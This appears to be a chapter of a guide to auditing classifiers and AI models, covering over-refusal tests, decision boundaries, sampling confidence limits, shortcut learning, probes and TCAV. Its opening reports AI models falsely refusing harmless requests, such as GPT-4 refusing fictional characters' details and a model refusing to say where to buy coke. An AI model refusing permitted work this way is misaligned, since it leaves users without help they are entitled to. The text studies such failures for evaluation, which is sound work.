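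A system prompt is text that an operator places ahead of the user's message. Mistral 7B without one looks nearly perfect in this table, but it also answered harmful questions, including the worst of them. A test with only harmless questions would have ranked it first, so the set needs harmful questions too. GPT-4 refused all but one of the harmful questions. Nearly all of its mistakes on the harmless ones were on requests for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. It fully refused 52% of those requests.

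Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. That explanation fits many of the cases, such as the refusal to say where to buy a can of coke, but it fits GPT-4's results less well, because GPT-4 seems not to take into account that the person doesn't exist. All these models are now old, but the test is still used, for example in *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security evaluations.

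### Moving along one property

Contrast pairs show that an answer changes somewhere between two inputs. To find where, an auditor can vary one property in small steps and hold the rest constant. In the classic experiment, the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of cups, mugs and bowls. According to the summary in *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (2021), people named the typical shapes consistently but disagreed about intermediate ones, such as a vessel too tall for a bowl and too wide for a cup.

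The figures below are invented to show how the method works. Suppose an auditor makes seven drawings of a vessel without a handle, each wider relative to its depth than the last, and asks 100 people whether each one is a cup or a bowl. An image classifier always gives the same answer to the same drawing, so the auditor gives it 100 versions of each, with small differences in angle and line thickness.

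| Width ÷ depth | People answering "bowl" (of 100) | Model answers of "bowl" (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.6 | 27 | 88 |
| 1.8 | 50 | 100 |
| 2.0 | 73 | 100 |
| 2.2 | 88 | 100 |
| 2.4 | 95 | 100 |

A logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that softmax gives for two categories, describes such data with two numbers. If r is the ratio of width to depth, the probability of "bowl" is

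P(bowl) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − m)/s))

The midpoint m is the ratio at which "bowl" and "cup" are equally likely, and s determines how gradually the answers change. Software fits both numbers to all the data at once, but two rows are enough for an estimate, because the curve turns into a straight line when one takes the log-odds:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = (r − m) / s

For people, the log-odds are ln(27/73) = −0.99 at a ratio of 1.6 and +0.99 at 2.0. They pass through zero halfway, so m is 1.8, and they rise by 1.99 over 0.4, so s is about 0.2. For the model, the log-odds go from −1.99 at 1.4 to +1.99 at 1.6, which gives m = 1.5 and s = 0.05. The boundary's width can be measured as the distance over which "bowl" goes from 25% to 75% of answers, which is 2 ln 3 × s, or about 2.2s. This width is 0.44 for people and 0.11 for the model.

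So the invented model switches to "bowl" too early and too sharply. If the auditor takes the majority's answer as correct, the model is wrong only between 1.5 and 1.8, and it would get a perfect score on a test that used only obvious cups and obvious bowls. The model's curve rises within a single step of the table, so the auditor would need a second series with much smaller steps between 1.4 and 1.6 to locate the boundary precisely.

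The human width could arise because each person wavers, or because each has a sharp boundary in a different place. In the invented data, the second explanation would mean that half of the people have personal boundaries between 1.58 and 2.02. Showing each person the same drawings twice would separate the two explanations. McCloskey and Glucksberg found that people change their own answers, which suggests that wavering explains at least part of the width. The difference affects the audit because a model with a sharp boundary at 1.8 would behave like a typical individual if people have sharp boundaries, but like nobody if each person wavers.

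A single series varies the drawings in only one way. Repeating it with a handle on every vessel might move the midpoint, and the size of the shift would show how much the handle affects the classification compared with the shape. A logistic curve also won't fit if the model starts to answer "plate" for the widest drawings, because the share of "bowl" answers then rises and falls, and no single midpoint describes it.

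### Looking for groups that fail together

The methods so far test boundaries that the auditor already suspects. A classifier may also fail on a type of case that nobody thought to test, and an average over all cases can hide that failure. Suppose a mole classifier is right on 97% of all photographs but on only 70% of those from one clinic. If that clinic supplies 5% of the photographs, including them lowers the overall accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points.

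The simplest search groups the test cases by their recorded attributes (clinic, camera, skin tone, age) and compares error rates across the groups and their combinations. A search through many groups can find one that looks bad by chance. If a classifier has a true error rate of 10% in each of 100 groups of 50 cases, more likely than not at least one group will have 11 or more errors, an apparent rate of 22% or higher. The auditor therefore has to choose the suspicious group on one set of cases and measure its error rate on another.

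Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, followed this order with Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds, which gives four groups. He fixed the rule for choosing a group in advance and applied it to validation images. He then ran the test by cutting birds out of new photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. The rule chose water birds on water in all five training runs. The network recognised 92% of those birds in the original photographs, 93.2% on a different water background, and 40.6% on a land background.

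Mansouri's rule uses the network's internal features, which an outsider wouldn't have. But choosing the least accurate of the groups with good overall accuracy led to the same group in every run, and that needs only outputs and labels. Only two groups were eligible, so this is weak evidence that the simpler rule would do as well in general. A search for high error alone could have missed the problem, because the network classified the vulnerable group well until the backgrounds changed.

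When correct labels are expensive, an auditor can choose which cases to have labelled first. Auditors commonly start with the cases that have the smallest margin, which is the difference between the two highest probabilities. An input with probabilities of 0.50 for cat and 0.45 for dog has a margin of 0.05, so it would be labelled early. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, point out that networks are often confidently wrong, and those errors have large margins, so they are labelled late. The point at (10, 20) in the cat and dog example would be among the last cases checked. The paper's method combines the margin with how much the network's probabilities changed between copies saved during training. On average it found errors earlier than competing methods, but it needs the saved copies, which only the developer has. Under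 any such ranking, the share of errors among the first cases labelled is not a direct estimate of the overall error rate, because the ranking is meant to put errors first.

### What a clean sample supports

To estimate the overall error rate, an auditor needs a random sample of the cases a system will face. Suppose the auditor draws 300 cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 0.049 for p = 1%. A system that is wrong at least 1% of the time would therefore produce no errors in less than 5% of such samples, so the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, finding no errors in n cases gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

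The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the 300 photographs are ten shots each of 30 moles, and the classifier is either right on all ten or wrong on all ten, then there are only 30 independent results and the limit is 9.5%. Real samples usually fall between full independence and this extreme. Several photographs of the same patient, or several messages from the same argument, should count as closer to one case.

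It also matters which cases the rate describes. If 1% of moles are malignant, a random sample of 300 contains about three malignant ones. A classifier that labels all 300 correctly has an overall error limit of 1%, but its miss rate on malignant moles could still be as high as 63%. To get the same 1% limit on missed cancers, an auditor needs a separate sample of about 300 malignant moles. Similarly, Mistral 7B refused none of the 25 harmless definition questions in XSTest, but a sample that small would support a limit of only 11% on the refusal rate, even if the questions were a random sample of some larger set. They aren't, because the researchers wrote them to be difficult, so no confidence limit carries over to the questions that users ask.

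Errors in the reference labels also limit an audit's accuracy. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to have an error rate of about 5%, and a larger sample will only make that false figure more precise. Before counting a disagreement as an error, the auditor should send it back to the labellers without telling them which answer came from the system.

### Defining a category, sorting into it and producing examples

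A language model can define a category, sort cases into it and produce examples of it. People who can do one of these can usually do the others, at least roughly, and examinations rely on this. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of models. They used seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the ABAB rhyme scheme. The models' definitions were correct about 94% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to sort cases, produce examples and edit text so that it did or did not fit the concept.

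"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" scores how badly models apply concepts they have defined correctly, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is chance. The average score was 0.55 for sorting examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. Guessing is wrong half the time on a yes-or-no question, so 0.55 means wrong answers on a little over a quarter of the sorting questions. That is fewer than the score might suggest, but still a lot for a model that can define the concept. The title refers to the sham villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great. The paper argues that a correct definition is good evidence of understanding only if whoever gives it makes the kinds of mistakes that people make.

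The gap between defining a category and sorting cases into it may be less strange than its name implies. Definitions of well-known terms appear on many web pages, while each sorting question presents a new case, so the sorting questions may simply be harder. Some of them also depend on judgement, such as whether a story shows a particular psychological bias, so part of the disagreement may come from the standard used to mark the answers. People show a similar gap. They can recognize games without being able to define "game", and students can often recite a definition that they can't apply. The study's numbers are also out of date, because the models it tested are well behind current ones. Even so, testing only definitions is inadequate. A regulator who asks a chatbot what harassment is, and gets an excellent answer, has learned very little about which messages it will treat as harassment.

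An auditor can also check a model's consistency without human labels by asking it for 50 examples of a category, then asking in a new conversation whether each example belongs. Every "no" is an inconsistency, whichever answer is right. Mancoridis and colleagues ran a similar check and found that models often rejected their own examples. A single answer can also be inconsistent. When asked how to kill time at an airport, Llama 2 first refused to suggest anything harmful or illegal, then listed some ways to pass the time.

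The wording of the question can also move the boundary. "Is a tomato a fruit?", "Would you call a tomato a fruit?" and "Which of these are fruit?" may get different answers from the same model, and so may the same options in a different order. An auditor should fix several wordings in advance, ask about every item in each wording, and report items with inconsistent answers separately from errors. If the answers change for 30 of 200 items, then 15% of the test depends on wording, which a single wording would not have shown. Asking about 200 items in four wordings gives 800 answers, but the confidence limit should still be based on 200 independent items. People's answers also change with wording and occasion, so the model's rate of change should be compared with people's on the same items.

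### What the audit leaves open

The confidence limit from 300 clean cases applies to a system that was fixed before the auditor drew the sample, and it doesn't cover later changes. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, worked out how much freedom a finite audit leaves a company to change its classifier. In their model, an auditor inspects the company's decisions on a limited number of cases and certifies the result. The company may then replace its classifier with any other that gives the same answers on those cases.

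They measure fairness by the gap between the approval rates of two groups. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, a gap of 0.10. After the audit, the lender could widen the gap by approving the 400 men it had refused and refusing the 500 women it had approved. That makes N = 900 decisions worth changing. If the auditor has inspected B cases, the lender can increase the gap by at least

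(N − B) / (size of the larger group)

With B = 300, this is (900 − 300)/1,000 = 0.60, so the gap can rise from 0.10 to 0.70. This assumes all 300 inspected cases were among the 900 that matter. A random 300 of the 2,000 applicants would include about 135 of those 900, and the gap could reach 0.87. Only an audit of all 900 would rule out any increase.

This is a worst case, because the company in the proof can choose any classifier, even one that memorises an answer for every applicant. When Verma and colleagues restricted the company to ordinary models, it had much less freedom to change its answers. With logistic regression on COMPAS, a set of records about whether criminal defendants reoffend, an audit of more than about 50 cases left very little freedom to change the answers for people the auditor hadn't inspected. A simple model can't change its answer for one person without also changing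 it for similar people, some of whom the auditor has inspected. Large neural networks are much more flexible, so the worst case is a better guide to them, though how much better is unclear.

The formula applies only to a gap between two groups, but the reasoning applies to any category. Agreement on the tested inputs does not logically constrain the system's answers on untested inputs. An auditor can generalize from one to the other only if the inputs are sampled at random while the system stays fixed, or if there is some limit on how sharply its answers can vary between similar inputs. An outsider can rely on random sampling but can rarely verify such a limit.

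A system's answers can also change without any bad faith. Removing Llama 2's system prompt more than halved its full refusals of harmless questions, even though the weights stayed the same. Meta removed the prompt partly because Röttger and colleagues had published an early version of their results. An audit report should therefore record the exact version and settings tested, including any system prompt.

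An outside auditor's best protection against later changes to the system is to keep testing it. A company can match its earlier answers on the inspected cases only if it knows which cases those were, so the auditor can keep them secret and draw new ones at random from the system's live decisions. Large changes then show up quickly. If the error rate had risen to 20%, the chance of finding no errors in 15 new cases would be 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%. But 300 new cases would almost certainly miss a change that affects one input in 100,000, and an auditor who can see only inputs and outputs would need some idea of where to look for it.

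## Does the category rest on the features it should?

An outside audit can show that a classifier gives the right answers without showing why. Suppose a fifth of the horse photographs in a collection have a photographer's name in one corner, and no other photographs do. Using the name lowers the training loss, so a classifier may learn to treat it as a sign of a horse. The name is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the category means. If the classifier recognises every horse photograph with the name, and 70% of the others by the horse's shape, it finds 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76% of the horses in test photographs from the same collection, but only 70% in photographs without the name. Testing on the same collection can't expose the shortcut, because the name appears in those photographs too.

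Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was watching his questioners' faces and couldn't answer when he couldn't see them.

### The photographer's tag

The tagged horse photographs are real and come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) studied two classifiers of this collection. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both were accurate on horses.

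The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to find out what each classifier relied on. This method passes the classifier's score for a category backwards through the computation, dividing it among the inputs at each step until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the original score, and colouring each pixel by its share gives a heatmap. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider. On some photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

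A heatmap only suggests a cause, so the researchers edited the photographs. Removing the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" answer but barely changed the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

The neural network also relied on a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so software padded the others at the edges. In photographs of aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to associate it with aeroplanes. Changing the style of padding strongly affected its answers. People had looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories without spotting the problem. The researchers found it by having a program group similar heatmaps, so that each group showed one way of reaching the answer. For the Fisher vector classifier, the same program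 sorted the horse heatmaps into four groups: horse and rider, a tag on an upright photograph, a tag on a wide one, and hurdles and other riding equipment.

### Shape against texture

Texture is a harder case than the tag, because an elephant's skin is part of the elephant, while a tag is not part of a horse. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether networks recognise objects mainly by texture or by shape. CNNs (convolutional neural networks, such as ResNet-50) are the standard kind of image network. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and outline drawings, which lack texture. But the networks had never trained on drawings, so the unfamiliar style might have caused the failure.

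The researchers therefore made photograph-like images with contradictory clues. A technique called style transfer took the shape from one picture and the texture from another, giving, for example, a cat with elephant skin. They combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 of textures to make 1,280 images in 16 categories. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then picked a category. An answer could match the shape, the texture or neither, and the score was

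shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People's shape share was 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

The preference for texture over shape seems to come more from the training pictures than from the network's design. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, texture no longer predicted the label, and a ResNet-50 trained on the result had a shape share of 81%. They also tested a network that could combine information only across patches of 9 by 9 pixels. On ordinary ImageNet, its top five answers included the right label 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the full network. On the repainted version, they included it 10.0% of the time. A network can therefore do fairly well on ImageNet using only tiny patches, and the loss does not penalise it for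 relying on them.

The shape share has since drawn heavy criticism. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the images are hard to recognise. People agreed well about the shapes (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.73) but poorly about the textures (0.29). Someone who can't tell that a texture comes from a clock is unlikely to choose "clock", so people's shape share of 96% partly reflects textures that are hard to recognise. The share also doesn't measure how much a network recognises. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same share as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

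The measured preference for shape over texture also depends on which answers the networks are allowed to give. When Kim and colleagues let networks choose among all their categories, the networks named 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures correctly on average. With the usual short list, they named 20% and 30% correctly. These averages imply that, for the same images, shapes made up 16% of the correct answers with all the categories and 40% with the short list.

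The images also give the texture more area, because it usually fills the background as well as the object. When the experiments in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed it from the background, the scores of ordinary networks rose about as much as they had after training on repainted images. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds that people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons of the 16 categories, and the icons were silhouettes.

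Burgert and colleagues dropped the conflict and measured how much accuracy a network loses when one kind of information is missing. They used 20 human participants and 800 photographs in 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares. They used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A smoothing filter reduced texture while keeping edges, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the untouched photographs.

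| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in texture bias. However, ResNet-50 may have lost less accuracy from smoothing than from shuffling partly because smoothing is a milder treatment. By their own measures, at nearly the same settings, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Comparisons between rows are more reliable than comparisons between columns, since the people and models all saw the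 same altered photographs. A basic ResNet-50 depends much more than people do on small details staying in place, and CLIP comes closest to people.

The features a category should rest on also depend on the category. Training the same network design on medical images made it depend more on colour, and training it on aerial and satellite photographs made it depend more on texture. Both shifts seem reasonable, since stains and skin lesions differ in colour, and farmland looks like a pattern from above.

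Kim and colleagues instead measure shape and texture separately, with pictures that show only one of them. Each picture scores 1 divided by the rank of the correct category in the network's list of answers, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. The texture preference is the average texture score divided by the sum of the average texture and shape scores. For ResNet-50 this is 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the style-transfer images. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because a network may recognise shape and texture equally well when each appears alone and still follow the texture when they disagree. But the claim that CNNs are biased towards texture now seems to be about one set of images, and there is stronger evidence that they rely heavily on small local details.

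### What current models rely on

Many newer systems join an image network to a language model so that users can ask questions about a picture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested such models on the style-transfer images with multiple-choice questions. The models' shape shares ran from 52.9% to 73.8%, above ResNet-50's and below people's. Changing only the wording of the question moved the share between 49% and 72%, with little effect on accuracy. So even for a fixed network, the features behind an answer can depend on how the user words the question. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a shift towards shape when language guides the training of an image network, though it also measured this with images whose texture and shape conflict.

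Texture is only one possible clue, and often the setting matters more. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for such clues. For each type of object, GPT-4 listed things that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranked photographs of hydrants by how clearly they showed a road. *SpurLens* took the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking and asked the model being tested, in three wordings, whether it could see a hydrant. It repeated this for every item on the list and kept the one with the largest gap between the two groups in how often the model answered yes.

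On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, Qwen3.5, an open model from 2026, recognised 96.9% of objects when their usual companion, something that often appears with them, was present and 86.4% when it was not. GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% and 67.6%. Across five models and three datasets, the gap ranged from 5.9 to 20.4 percentage points. The companions also made models report objects that weren't there. On ImageNet photographs without the object, Qwen3.5 reported it 18.8% of the time when the companion was present and 1.9% when it was not. Telling a model to ignore misleading backgrounds, or even naming the companion, did not remove the problem.

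These gaps are probably somewhat too large, because choosing the largest of many gaps favours those that are large partly by chance. The auditor's search for groups that fail has the same problem, although the researchers did compare their gaps with a random baseline. The photographs also differ in more than the companion. A hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or half hidden, which would make it harder for anyone to recognise. The method is a good way to find companions that a classifier may rely on, but confirming that it does requires editing the photographs.

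In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, discarding the poor results by hand. They made similar changes to logos, flags and board games. Five leading models of early 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the original pictures correctly, but their average accuracy on the altered pictures was 17.05%. It was 1.01% for three-legged birds and 2.50% for five-legged mammals. About 76% of all answers to the altered pictures matched the familiar fact, such as four legs for a dog.

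This shortcut works in the opposite direction from the horse tag. The model identifies the category correctly, then infers the number of legs from it instead of counting them in the picture. People also make inferences from categories, which is right for an ordinary dog half hidden by a sofa but wrong when the question is about this particular picture. Painting out the background raised accuracy by about 21 points, which suggests that the surroundings pushed the model toward the familiar answer, though a plain background may also make legs easier to count.

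Models sometimes report what an image shows even when it is unusual. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), models shown objects in unexpected colours reported the colour in the picture on 64% to 79% of the unblurred images. A colour covers a large area and needs no counting, which may be why models report an unexpected colour more often than an extra leg. The two studies also tested different models, so progress since early 2025 could explain some of the difference.

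*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 kinds of misleading association from ordinary picture questions. The best of 15 models scored 37.1%, but the researchers built the collection from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, so the low scores don't indicate everyday error rates. Fine-tuning on examples of such associations raised performance to 78.40%, including on kinds that were not in the training examples. This gain is the more useful result because it suggests that a model can learn not to rely on misleading associations in general.

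### Editing one feature

The most direct test of which features a category depends on is an edit, in which the tester changes one feature, keeps everything else the same and observes the output. A contrast pair uses the same idea to check whether an answer is right, while an edit is used here to find which feature produced the answer.

The edit needs a control, because any alteration may disturb a network. Suppose a classifier calls 90 of 100 tagged photographs "horse", but only 45 after the tester paints over the tag. If the tester instead paints over a patch of the same size in the opposite corner, the classifier still calls 88 of them "horse". Painting itself then accounts for about 2 of the 45 lost answers, and the tag for about 43. Pasting the tag onto 100 photographs of cars tests whether the tag alone is enough to produce the answer "horse". Lapuschkin and colleagues tried both removal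 and insertion, which makes their case convincing.

If editing a feature changes the network's output, the network uses that feature, at least on those inputs, provided that the edit changed nothing else that matters. That condition is hard to meet. Hosseini and colleagues deleted the parts of the input that covered an object, then asked whether the object was present. On one dataset, Qwen2-VL still answered yes for 50.2% of the photographs whose remaining contents were most strongly associated with the object, 37.2% of those with the weakest association, and 6.6% of completely black images. The gap between the first two figures is consistent with reliance on the setting. But a hydrant-shaped hole may itself hint at a hydrant, and networks are not usually trained on pictures with holes in them.

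Removing a feature can show that a classifier uses it, but if the score doesn't change, the classifier may still use the feature. Suppose a classifier's "horse" score equals the stronger of two signals, one from a tag in the image and one from the horse's outline. If the signals are equally strong, removing only the tag or only the outline leaves the score unchanged, while removing both lowers it. A tester who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the classifier used neither.

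### Reading a feature with a probe

Editing a picture is easy when the feature is a tag and hard when it is something like "taken in a hospital". A tester with access to the network's representations can instead use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a representation, such as whether the photograph came from a hospital. If the probe predicts the property accurately on new photographs, the representation contains that information.

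A powerful probe may succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. As a control, they gave every distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45 part-of-speech tags, so that "cat" might always count as a verb and "ran" always as an adjective. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control.

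| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe is 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but it can also learn almost any list of tags, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was more accurate than one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity, at 31.4. The first layer may be slightly more accurate because it identifies the word more clearly, which makes memorising easier.

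Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word one fixed random tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this is a rather trivial task that doesn't resemble language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. If that were so, a probe should do equally well on them whatever representation it reads. Both objections concern how to interpret a particular score, and some control is still needed.

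A control has to match the shortcut that the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which of a language model's internal states will help it recover a correct answer when transplanted. Early states in a chain of reasoning help more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One of the controls shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but breaks any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this control. The average advantage was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

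Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. In the two-number cat and dog network, the cat score minus the dog score is 2y − 2x. Suppose every indoor photograph has a larger x + y than every outdoor one. A probe that adds the two numbers then identifies indoor photographs perfectly. But moving a photograph from (1, 3) to (2, 4) changes the sum from 4 to 6 and leaves the difference between the scores at 4, so the probability of "cat" stays at 0.98. The network encodes whether the photograph is indoors but doesn't use that to choose between cat and dog. If an auditor found a probe that could tell which clinic took each photograph in a mole classifier, that would be a reason to edit the clinic information inside the network and see whether the output changes, but not yet evidence that the classifier relies on it.

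### Matching single units to labelled regions

A probe can combine all the numbers in a representation, whereas *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) examines single units. It uses a large set of images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. In the convolutional layers of an image network, a unit gives a separate value for each location in the picture, so a tester can mark where the unit responds strongly and compare that area with the labelled regions.

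Overlap is usually measured by dividing the area shared by the unit's strong response and the labelled region by the total area they cover together. If a unit responds strongly in 40 squares of a grid, the region labelled "dog" covers 50, and 30 squares belong to both, the overlap is 30 / (40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5. Researchers total these areas over many pictures and give the unit the label that fits best, if the fit is good enough.

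The researchers also tested whether single units match the labels more often than random mixtures of units do. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a follow-up, reports that single units were significantly more interpretable than the mixtures.

A good match shows that the unit tends to respond where the labelled thing is in that set of pictures, but not that the network's answer depends on the unit. The tester could check that by switching the unit off. The unit may also respond to something that nobody labelled. If no unit matches a feature, the network may still have it, because the information may lie in a combination of units. In the cat and dog network, (1, 3) and (5, 6) are cats while (2, 1) and (7, 5) are dogs. No cut-off on x or y alone separates them, but y − x is positive for the cats and negative for the dogs.

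### Sensitivity to a named concept

Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, combines parts of a probe and an edit. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for questions such as whether a network's "zebra" score depends on stripes. The tester collects perhaps 30 photographs of striped things and a batch of random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their representations at some layer. The concept direction is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped photographs. It is scaled to length 1 and written as v in the formula below.

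The next step asks what happens to the zebra score when a representation moves a tiny distance along v. For a photograph x, the rate of change is

S(x) = gradient of the zebra score at x · v

This is a directional derivative. A positive value means that a little more "stripedness" raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which the value is positive:

TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

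If S is positive for 70 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.7.

A TCAV score means little without a comparison, because any set of photographs, even a random one, yields a direction and therefore a score. The cat and dog network is an extreme case because the gradient of the cat score in its last layer is (1, 3) for every photograph. For v = (0.6, 0.8), S is 0.6 + 2.4 = 3 everywhere, so the TCAV score is 1. But half of all directions have a positive dot product with (1, 3), so half of all random concepts would also score 1, and the other half would score 0. In earlier layers the gradient varies between photographs, and random concepts can score anything from 0 to 1.

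Kim and colleagues therefore train the concept direction many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random photographs each time. A meaningful concept should give similar scores in every run, whereas the scores of a meaningless one should scatter around 0.5. A t-test checks whether the average differs from 0.5. If the scores for stripes average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.1/√500 = 0.0045, so the average is about 45 standard errors above 0.5. An average of 0.52 would also be more than four standard errors above 0.5, so passing the test doesn't show that the effect is large. The 500 runs also share the same striped photographs, so they are less independent than the t-test assumes. Running the whole procedure on sets of random photographs in place of the striped ones gives a better sense of what chance produces.

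A high score that passes these checks shows that a small move in the concept direction raises the class score for most examples, but the direction may represent more than stripes. Kim and colleagues built a direction from photographs of chief executives and ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to it. Pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because executives often wear pinstriped suits. The researchers suggest using such rankings to check what a direction represents.

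The TCAV score also ignores the size of S. If 70 photographs have an S of 0.01 and 30 have an S of −1, the score is 0.7, but the average of S is −0.293, so a small move towards the concept lowers the class score on average. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) uses a variant that takes this average. The paper is about attacks that make tools of this kind give misleading results, which matters to an auditor if the company under audit supplies the network or the concept photographs.

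### Planting a fault to test the tests

A tool's explanation of a real network is hard to check because nobody knows in advance what the network relies on. Researchers get around this by planting a fault and checking whether a tool, or a person using it, finds it. Kim and colleagues tested TCAV this way, using a dataset in which they knew roughly how much each concept mattered. TCAV scores closely matched each concept's known importance, but people could not work out that importance from saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the network's output.

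*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) tested explanation methods on several kinds of planted fault, including a misleading background and wrong labels in the training data. Methods that assign importance to each pixel could reveal the background but could not reliably distinguish mislabelled training examples from normal ones. In the user study, people decided whether a model was defective mainly from its predictions, even when they could see the explanations.

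This result affects how to interpret a detection rate. If users mostly judge by the predictions, some of them will catch a fault without any explanation, so the rate with explanations needs to be compared with the rate without them. The false alarm rate matters too. Flagging eight of ten faulty models is much less impressive if the reviewer also flags six of ten sound ones.

Planted faults also tend to be easier to find than natural ones, because the tester knows what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) mainly argues that identifying the misleading signal in the first place is the harder task, and that explanation methods may fail at it in practice. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) adds that many experiments show users only examples that contain the fault. In the horse-tag example,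 suppose one photograph in 20 shows a horse and a fifth of the horses have tags. A reviewer who looks at ten random heatmaps has a 9.6% chance of seeing a tag (1 − 0.99¹⁰). With ten random heatmaps of horses, the chance is 89%. An experiment that shows only tagged horses raises it to 100%, whether or not the reviewer understands what the tag means.

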